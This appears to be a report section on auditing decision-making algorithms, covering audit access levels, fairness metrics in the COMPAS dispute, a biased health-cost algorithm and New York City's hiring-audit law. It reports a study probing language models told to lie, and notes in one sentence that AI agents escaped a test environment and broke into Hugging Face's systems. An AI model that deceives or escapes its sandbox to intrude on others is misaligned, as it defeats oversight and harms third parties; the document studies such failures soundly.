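The audit then compared the candidates with Barcelona's workforce. The balance of men and women was similar in both, but the records contained nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6 percent of the workforce. Older people may never have registered, employers or analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

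Men and women appeared to do equally well in the process as a whole. Women were 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hiring figure comes from incomplete records, since the agency did not routinely follow up with employers. More importantly, the balance disappeared when the audit separated the shortlists by type of job.

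| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Under a common American benchmark, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination, and two of these ratios are below it. Women also matched with vacancies whose minimum pay was €1,147 a year lower on average, and their matches had lower minimum pay within 15 of 20 sectors. Analysts shortlisted 3.51 percent of candidates recorded as non-binary or other, compared with 11.89 percent of men, although the non-binary or other group had only 285 records.

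Finally, the audit followed the shortlists over time. The gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell by about half. An auditor who looked only at 2022 would have found a much fairer system than one who looked only at 2017, though the agency documented no deliberate change.

Galdón-Clavell does not claim to know what caused the disparities, which could have come from who registered, from TalentClue or from the analysts. The records lacked qualifications, skills and experience, and a quarter of them lacked the candidate's sex. The tests probably overstate the statistical significance of the disparities, because they treat each pairing as independent even though one person can appear in many.

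The audit found a great deal without access to the platform's code, though it needed five years of the agency's own records. Seeing TalentClue's ranking method would have helped to locate the cause, but so would a log of the analysts' keywords, which involves no trade secret. The agency could not inspect the system it had bought, and it had kept too few notes on its own part in the process.

### From black-box to white-box access

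*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the system assigned to each possible answer. White-box access lets the auditor retrain the model and inspect all of it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input). Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation, the developer's own test results and details of how people use the system.

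Black-box testing can reveal a lot about a formula that only adds up fixed amounts, like Idaho's. If such a formula has 50 yes-or-no factors that don't interact, an auditor can work out the whole formula from 51 test cases by changing one answer at a time.

Most systems are not so simple, and Casper and colleagues give several reasons why testing from outside is not enough. There are too many possible inputs to test them all. Arkansas nurses asked 286 questions, and even if each had only two answers, there would be about 10^86 combinations. An auditor has to guess which combinations matter and can miss a rare failure. An outsider also cannot test the parts separately, and may not notice that a filter is hiding a fault in the model behind it. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased. A developer who knows the test can change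 the answers it covers without fixing the underlying fault.

Explanations drawn from outputs alone are also unreliable. An auditor who changes one input and sees a different decision may be wrong about why the decision changed. This is a problem for Stewart's proposal to let people resubmit altered versions of their data, though it matters less if they only want to show that a decision is inconsistent.

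White-box access lets an auditor calculate which small change to an input would most affect the output, and so search for failures directly instead of by trial and error. It can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a chatbot flatters users by echoing their politics. Sample conversations can only show that it did not do so in those cases. If the auditor finds that the model's internal values contain no information about whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot will not do so in other conversations.

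*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit and has advantages over deeper access: the results show how the system actually behaves, the same methods work whatever is inside, auditors can test cases that have not yet arisen, and the company reveals less. Google went further in 2021, when it told European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit when an auditor only reads code, as the argument over Reddit suggests, but an auditor with white-box access can also run the system.

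The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than the minimum access. Until recently, researchers had few measurements to help determine which audits need more.

### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much of each an audit needs. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the audited model a probe could access, how many queries or examples it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power. They ran each combination 64 times, on three tasks.

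The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, here the difference between two groups in how often a model gives a positive result. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, deliberately making some fairer than others. They used 1,155 to train the probes and 253 for the final test. Each probe received between 4 and 100 queries.

Data and computing power mattered most. For all but the smaller probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Full access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Internal access helped less because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs already has the information needed to measure it.

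The second task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers for this. They scored each probe by how often it rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe could see | Average gain in score |
|---|---|
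| Yes-or-no answer only | none (score about 0.50) |
| Also the model's raw score | 0.08 |
| Also the layer nearest the output | 0.06 |
| Also the middle layer | almost none |
| Also the layer nearest the input | 0.05 |

With only the yes-or-no answers, no amount of data or computing power helped. The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still carries traces of the data that actually went in. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely helped. Even with these gains, the average score was only about 0.69, so many of these manipulations were still hard to spot with full access.

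The third task was to detect whether a language model was lying. The researchers used four publicly downloadable models, Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 24 to 72 billion weights each. They counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. Giving a probe access to one internal layer raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe with one layer and 100 examples scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 for a probe with 3,000 examples and no internal access. A probe with both the layer and the 3,000 examples scored 0.98.

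These results did not carry over well to other kinds of lying. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it would not normally give, Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. More access or more data sometimes lowered scores on new lies, perhaps because the probes learned the details of one type of lie too closely. A regulator that certified a lie detector on one set of examples could easily be misled about how well it detects other lies.

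Goyal and colleagues caution that they studied only three tasks and that better methods might do more with the same resources. Their classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, while a benefits system may have hundreds. They trained the probes on more than a thousand models whose true fairness gaps they knew, but a real auditor usually has one model and does not know its gap. Because the study was about internal layers, it does not measure the value of training records or staff interviews, which were the crucial evidence in Idaho and Barcelona.

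The broad pattern is still useful for writing rules. An auditor who wants to compare how often a hiring tool selects men and women should first ask for a large set of complete records. An auditor who doubts the company's answers are honest needs deeper access to the system. Companies can supply misleading evidence in many ways, so a law that gives auditors only query access requires them to trust the company a good deal.

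### Protecting secrets and personal data

Companies resist deeper access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data, or let someone steal a dangerous model. Refusing white-box access does not remove these risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and work out features of a model. The records a fairness audit needs can also be more sensitive than the code, since they may include a person's sex, origin and income.

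Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection against leaks. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then send them to the company's servers, which would run them on the real model and return the results without letting anyone copy it. Auditors who need more freedom could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Contracts and laws could also require confidentiality and ban conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors bound by such rules might be no more likely to leak than employees, whom rival companies regularly try to hire.

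Auditors can work inside a company's offices and still lack access to important evidence. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Such confidentiality terms protect secrets, but they also let the audited company decide how much of the audit the public can see.

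An agency can use cryptography to prove that it followed a rule fixed in advance, without revealing the rule. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article by Joshua Kroll and colleagues in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, describes how. Before making any decisions, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This is a string of characters that doesn't reveal the rule but prevents the agency from later swapping in another one without being caught. The agency commits to each person's data in the same way. With each decision, it issues a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone confirm that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives that result, while revealing neither. A court can later order the agency to reveal the rule.

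In the example of the city that suspends 1,000 tenants' rent payments, every tenant could check that the city had applied the same rule to all 20,000 tenants. This would rule out an official adding a name to the list by hand or lowering the threshold halfway through. The method would also defeat the trick in Goyal and colleagues' second task, because a response computed from someone else's data would not match the commitment. But producing such proofs for large models takes a lot of computing.

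The proof shows only that the agency applied its rule consistently, not that the data are true or the rule lawful. Michigan and Australia could have given valid proofs that they averaged everyone's income in the same way. To find that the averaging was wrong, someone would still have had to read the sealed rule or test it.

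## What can an audit measure, and how sure can it be?

Even with complete records, an auditor has to decide what to calculate. Two reasonable calculations on the same records can lead to opposite verdicts on a system, and with a small sample either verdict may be due to chance.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest calculation requires knowing only whether the system selected each person and which group they belong to, though employers often don't know the group. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system selects. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If hiring software shortlists 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent, and the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80.

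The usual pass mark comes from guidelines adopted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and three other agencies. Regulators generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group. The guidelines do not cover age or disability. The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring methods need a justification. Failing it does not prove discrimination, and an employer with a low ratio can usually keep using a test if a proper study shows that it is valid for the job. Regulators can also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, or overlook a larger one based on small numbers.

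The impact ratio depends heavily on which outcome the auditor counts. Suppose a fraud system suspends 4 percent of one group's claims and 2 percent of another's. If the auditor counts the claims that aren't suspended, the rates are 96 and 98 percent, so the ratio is 0.98 and the system passes easily, even though it suspends the first group's claims twice as often. When the harm is rare and serious, an auditor should also compare the rates of harm.

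Balanced overall results can also hide an imbalance at one stage of hiring. If a screening test rejects more women than men and interviewers then favour the women who remain, equal numbers of men and women may be hired, but the women who failed the test have still lost their chance. Under the 1978 guidelines, regulators who find no adverse impact in the whole process usually don't examine the separate stages.

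### How much could be chance?

The women's ratio of 0.80 comes from only 200 applicants. As a record of what happened to them it is exact. As an estimate of how the software treats men and women in general, it is very uncertain. The standard calculation works with the logarithm of the ratio:

Standard error = √(1/40 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100) = 0.158

95% interval = 0.80 × e^(±1.96 × 0.158) = 0.59 to 1.09

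So the results are compatible with software that selects women at about three-fifths of the men's rate, and also with software that slightly favours women. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the interval narrows to between 0.78 and 0.83. Even then, the auditor can't tell which side of 0.80 the true ratio is on, though the software clearly selects women less often.

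Small audits also produce false alarms. Software that selects half of each group in the long run would still fail the four-fifths rule in about 11 percent of audits with 100 people in each group. If it selected only a tenth of each group, it would fail in about 59 percent of such audits. For a job with few places and few applicants, an impact ratio without an interval gives almost no information about the software.

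The problem gets worse when auditors look at smaller groups, such as Black women over 40. They often need to do this because a system can treat women and Black applicants well on average but not Black women. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), proposes that auditors test each gap statistically instead of comparing a single number with a fixed threshold. The method uses a conventional significance test for large groups. For small groups, it uses Bayesian inference, which works better with few cases. It also calculates the smallest disparity an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

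By a simple calculation, if a system selects about half the people in two groups of equal size, the gap between the groups' selection rates must reach about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant with 100 people in each group. With 20 people in each, it must reach 31 points, and with 10,000, only 1.4. An audit that finds "no significant disparity" in a group of 20 has ruled out very little, and its report should state the smallest gap it could have found. Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding a disparity where none exists. An auditor who makes 20 independent comparisons of a fair system, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

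### The dispute over COMPAS

Impact ratios don't measure whether the system's decisions were right. The best-known argument about measuring mistakes is about COMPAS, the risk tool in the Loomis case. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the news organisation tested it in 2016.

Reporters used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, then matched names and dates of birth to court and jail records to see whom the police had arrested again within two years. They checked 400 random cases and found matching errors in 3.75 percent. Scores range from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted 5 or more, which the developer labels medium or high, as a prediction of rearrest. They dropped people with less than two years of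 data, which left 7,214. The results for the two largest groups were as follows.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those not rearrested | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those rearrested | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rearrested, among those scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

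ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, and white defendants who were rearrested were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the last row was the right test. Among both Black and white defendants, about six in ten of those with a medium or high score were rearrested, so such a score meant nearly the same thing for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that another group of critics showed COMPAS was also well calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had about the same chance of rearrest. The gap in false alarms persists at higher cut-offs, which weakens some critics' objection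 that the reporters had set the cut-off too low. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk.

The reporters had published their data, so both sides could reproduce each other's numbers, and an outsider could find a mistake that both had missed. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in how the reporters built the two-year dataset. The figures in the table come from that dataset, so they need some caution, but the disagreement does not depend on their exact values.

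### Why no tool could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova showed that the two sides were asking for things that no imperfect tool could deliver together. Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no prediction performs in a group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group that is in fact rearrested.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who are rearrested.
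- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged among those who are not rearrested.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people not flagged among those who are rearrested.

The four always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 50 percent in group A and 25 percent in group B.

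| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rearrested | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, flagged (60%) | 300 | 150 |
| Total flagged, if 60% of flags are right | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged by mistake | 200 | 100 |
| People not rearrested | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13% |

The gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates, even though nobody treated group A more harshly when building the tool. With different base rates, the gap arises whenever a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the tool misses the same share of true cases in each.

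A designer can close the gap in false positive rates only by creating a different gap between the groups. The designer could flag 200 more people in group B who would not be rearrested. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 40 percent, but a flag would be right 60 percent of the time in A and only 33 percent in B. Alternatively, the designer could flag far fewer people in A while keeping those flags right 60 percent of the time. A's false positive rate would fall to 13 percent, but the tool would miss 80 percent of the people in A who are rearrested, compared with 40 percent in B.

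Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They set three conditions. First, scores must be calibrated in each group, so that 30 percent of the people with a score of 0.3 have the predicted outcome. Second, people who have the outcome must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, the same must be true of people who don't have it.

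The core of the argument is short. Call the average score y for people who have the outcome and x for those who don't. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so

p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore (1 − p)·x = p·(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation can hold for both only if their base rates, p, are equal or the tool predicts perfectly (x = 0 and y = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software.

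### Who should choose the measure?

An audit law that requires a system to be "unbiased" without naming a measure lets whoever runs the audit choose one. On the Broward County data, the developer could report that medium and high scores were about equally reliable for both races. A critic could report the false positive rates, or apply the four-fifths rule to low scores, which 41 percent of Black defendants and 65 percent of white defendants received. The resulting impact ratio is 0.63, well below the 0.8 the rule requires. A company that calculates all three measures before its audit can ask the auditor to use the one it passes.

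Different people need different measures. A judge deciding how far to trust a high score needs the PPV, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the risk of getting a high score anyway. Which measure matters most also depends on what a high score leads to. In a simple case that Chouldechova analyses, everyone with a high score gets a longer sentence. If the extra time were twelve months, then by the reporters' error rates, among defendants who would not be rearrested, Black defendants would serve on average 12 × (0.4485 − 0.2345) = 2.6 months more than white defendants. If a high score led instead to drug treatment or help with finding work, the greater worry might be the 48 percent of white reoffenders who received low scores and would have missed out on that help.

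These are decisions about which people should bear a system's mistakes. Statisticians can work out the consequences of each option, but they have no special authority to choose one. A legislature has that authority, and so does a regulator that consults the public first. Either could set different measures for sentencing and hiring. The organisations that build, sell or use a system should not choose, because they have too much at stake. A law can also limit the harm from a poor choice by requiring the auditor to publish the underlying counts for each group, so that anyone can calculate the other measures.

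A government's choice may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department's legal advisers declared that the 1978 guidelines containing the four-fifths rule are unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the guidelines make employers liable for unequal results whether or not they likely intended to discriminate, and so push them to decide by race. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it than others. Under the opinion's reading of the law, a challenger must prove that a particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. The employer would only have to show that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

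The opinion doesn't change the statute. Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact*, a law firm's note to employers, points out that the Supreme Court ruling that first recognised disparate-impact liability still stands, that states including California and New York enforce their own versions, and that a later administration could reverse the opinion. The EEOC may soon rescind the guidelines. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November, effective January 2027, though this would not bind other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review.

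Auditors can calculate an impact ratio whatever happens to the guidelines, but an audit law that takes its pass mark from them could lose that pass mark. If courts adopt the Justice Department's view, a ratio for the whole hiring process will be much less useful to applicants than evidence about which stage caused the gap and what could replace that stage.

### Is the system predicting the right thing?

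None of these measures tests the predicted outcome itself, which in Broward County was a new arrest. Arrest records, like the crime records that PredPol used, can partly reflect how the police work, so a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while exaggerating how often one of them offends. Comparing the error rates in a different way would not reveal this, because all of them are calculated from the same arrest records.

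Auditors call a system valid if it measures or predicts what its users need to know. In hiring, the EEOC guidelines accept three kinds of evidence for validity. An employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait that matters for doing the work well.

The clearest example of an invalid target comes from health care. Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such algorithm, typical of tools used on roughly 200 million people a year. They had the scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the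 programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs and used them as a measure of medical need. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing what the algorithm predicted, so that it no longer relied on cost alone, reduced the bias by 84 percent.

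An auditor who tested only how well the algorithm predicted costs could easily have passed it. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes it as "competently predicting the wrong thing". The paper calls for every important audit to record who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the predicted quantity is a good stand-in for the real goal. It also argues that the people affected should have a say in the objective before launch. These steps would not have guaranteed a better algorithm, but they would have made the hospital or the developer defend the use of cost in writing.

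The medical records were more useful here than the code would have been, because they gave the researchers a second measure of need to compare with cost. That measure may be imperfect too, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. In that case, the true gap in need was larger than the recorded one.

### Looking behind the group averages

Two recent lines of research address why a gap exists, or whether a balanced result conceals unequal treatment. Ferrara describes a test for rankings that compares members of different groups after accounting for relevant qualifications, to distinguish gaps those qualifications explain from gaps they don't. Someone still has to decide which qualifications are relevant. If an employer counts unbroken employment as a qualification, a penalty for maternity leave will count as explained.

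Ferrara's other test is meant to detect biases that cancel out. Software might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that it selects men and women at the same rate despite treating them differently. The auditor first calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's sex from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the basis for the software's decisions differs between the groups. The test may be too sensitive, because men and women who differ in something as legitimate as years of experience would also have different contributions.

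Group averages can't show whether an individual applicant was rejected unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests decisions one at a time. The audit takes an applicant's record, changes the protected characteristics and their close proxies to those of the most favoured group, and submits it again. If a rejection turns into an acceptance, the audit flags the decision. Stewart similarly proposes that people resubmit altered versions of their own data, but here the auditor does it for everyone.

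Barach tried the method on a set of census records, using an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for getting through a job screening. Reviewers who followed the method's ranking would have found 55 percent of the harmed candidates by checking 5 percent of the decisions, compared with 6 percent if they had picked cases by group membership. This result is partly circular, because the study counts rejected candidates as harmed if the same alteration used in the method would reverse their rejection. Correcting the flagged decisions still left a substantial gap between the groups. The features that Barach had classed as merit (education, working hours and type of employment) were correlated with the protected characteristics, and the test does not alter them.

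### Outcomes nobody observes

To calculate error rates, an auditor must know how each decision turned out, but many decisions prevent anyone from finding out. For example, an employer never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Suppose software picks 100 of 1,000 applicants and 80 of them turn out to be good employees. The employer knows that the PPV is 80 percent. If a tenth of the 900 rejected applicants would also have been good, the software found 80 of 170 good candidates, or 47 percent. If half of them would have been good, it found only 15 percent. The employer's records are identical in both cases. Impact ratios don't depend on outcomes, which is a practical reason to use them in hiring. But for the same reason, a hiring tool can pass its audit without anyone knowing whether it works.

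The gap is smaller in criminal justice but still affects the results. Broward County mainly used COMPAS to help decide whom to release before trial, and people in jail have little chance to be rearrested. If judges detained someone because of a high score, a correct prediction could later look like a false positive. ProPublica removed time in custody from one of its analyses, but no adjustment can show what a detained person would have done if released. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided the problem because the hospital kept medical records for patients whether or not they got into the programme.

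The direct solution is to accept a small random sample of the people the system would reject and see what happens. An employer could interview some low-scoring applicants, and a benefits agency could pay some suspicious claims while officials check them. Courts could hardly release defendants at random to test a risk score, but they can compare the results of judges who follow the score with those of judges who often release people despite it.

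### What would have happened without the software?

ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests. It did not measure how well Broward County's judges would have predicted the same arrests without the scores, or how their mistakes would have been distributed between Black and white defendants. The error rates it found show that the tool made serious mistakes, but they are not enough to decide whether the county should stop using it.

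An audit that supports such a decision has to compare the system with the process it replaced. Suppose a hiring tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 for women, and the recruiters it replaced had one of 0.60. An employer who dropped the tool for failing the four-fifths rule and went back to the recruiters would make matters worse for women. But improving on a bad process is a low standard. A tool that many employers share could also shut the same applicants out of every job, whereas recruiters with different prejudices may each reject different people. A sensible law might require a system both to meet a fixed standard and to improve on what came before.

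The auditor should also measure how people use the system, because the final decisions may be fairer or less fair than the scores. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants used an algorithm's advice in a way that made their predictions harsher for Black defendants.

Deployers need to collect this evidence before they switch to the software. If the old process left as few records as Barcelona's analysts did, a deployer can run both processes side by side for a few months and hide the software's results from the staff.

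### How long does a finding last?

An audit describes a system during a particular period, and its results can go out of date even if the code doesn't change. The equation from the COMPAS dispute shows how. If a tool has false positive and false negative rates of 40 percent, and half of the population has the predicted outcome, a flag is right 60 percent of the time. If that half later falls to a quarter and the error rates stay the same, a flag is right only 33 percent of the time. A fraud system that officials tested when fraud was common could later accuse mostly innocent people if fraud became rarer.

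Applicants also change their behaviour, and developers update their products. Either could help explain why Barcelona's shortlisting gap narrowed without any recorded change of policy. The EEOC guidelines allow an employer to keep using a validated test only until it should "reasonably be reviewed for currency", but they set no fixed date for that review.

A yearly audit can miss a fault for up to twelve months, so regulators could ask for another audit after any change to the model, its data or the threshold. Deployers can also track selection rates and overturned decisions every month. They should expect false alarms, since twelve monthly tests of a stable system, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm in 46 percent of years. A monthly warning is a good reason to investigate a system, but is rarely enough on its own to conclude that the system is faulty.

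## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software. Employers who use certain hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools every year and publish the results. Researchers have found few of these audits, and many of those reveal little about how an employer's software treats applicants.

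### What Local Law 144 requires

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, wrote a detailed rule, revised it after two rounds of public comment, and began enforcement on 5 July 2023. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, classify or recommend people. The law applies if an employer or employment agency uses the software to "substantially assist or replace" someone's judgment in screening applicants or choosing employees for promotion.

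The law covers even tools that only filter applications at the first stage. According to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), it does not cover tools that search a database of CVs or invite people to apply, because the people they find or invite have not yet applied for a particular job. The law therefore does not protect people who lose out because software never showed them a vacancy.

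An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios (each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer must post these figures on its website, along with the source of the data, the number of people whose sex or race is unknown, and the date it began using the tool.

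Employers must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to apply elsewhere.

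The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law sets no pass mark. DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results of a ...". Under this law, an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.30 for Black applicants and keep using the tool. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

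### Who decides whether the law applies?

DCWP's rule gives "substantially assist or replace" a narrow meaning. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. In its hiring decisions, the first gives the score a weight of 40 percent, and experience and a writing test 30 percent each. The second weights all three equally. Only the first needs an audit, although a biased score could keep applicants from getting a job at either. Outsiders can't see these weights, and a recruiter who glances at a score before reading a CV may not know how much it affected the decision. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and doesn't have to tell the city what it decided or why.

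Soon after enforcement began, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 employers (5 percent) had posted an audit report and 13 (3 percent) had posted a notice to applicants.

The 95 percent of employers for whom the students found no audit report were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, or may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Some may have sent notices by email or put their reports where the students didn't look. Others may never have heard of the law, may have still been looking for an auditor, or may have had an audit done and kept it private to avoid legal trouble. A job seeker who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell which of these explanations applies.

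Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When a company publishes no report, outsiders cannot show that it broke the law, because they don't know whether the law applied to it. Researchers can therefore count only the employers that comply. The published results may also be unrepresentative, since employers with good results have less reason to withhold them.

### What the published audits contain

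*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search, which ran for about 18 months and took hundreds of hours. The team, which included staff of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), found 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. These contained 116 audits, because one report could cover several tools or jobs. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. An industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants, but such software doesn't always score people, and not all of the companies hire in New York.

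Of the 116 audits, 53 percent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the level below which a gap counts as a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. This finding and the earlier study's, that 96 percent of ratios were above 0.8, can both be true because each audit reports many ratios. The first model audit in the city's rule has 23, and if each ratio had an independent 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, about 61 percent of such audits would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios will also be due to chance. DCWP set no standard for statistical significance, and its second model audit gives ratios for groups of four people.

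Many reports broke the rule in ways any reader could spot. In 86 percent of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires. In 54 percent, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024, although some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools.

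The rule itself allowed other weaknesses. It lets an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose a large employer's software selects 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,500 of 5,000 women, while a small employer with a stricter cut-off selects 50 of 100 men and only 20 of 100 women. The small employer's impact ratio for women is 0.40, but the pooled ratio is 0.99, and both employers can publish the pooled ratio.

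Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. Gerchick and colleagues found what looked like the same results for HireVue's hiring software tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. They call these "silent duplicates" because the reports did not explain the overlap.

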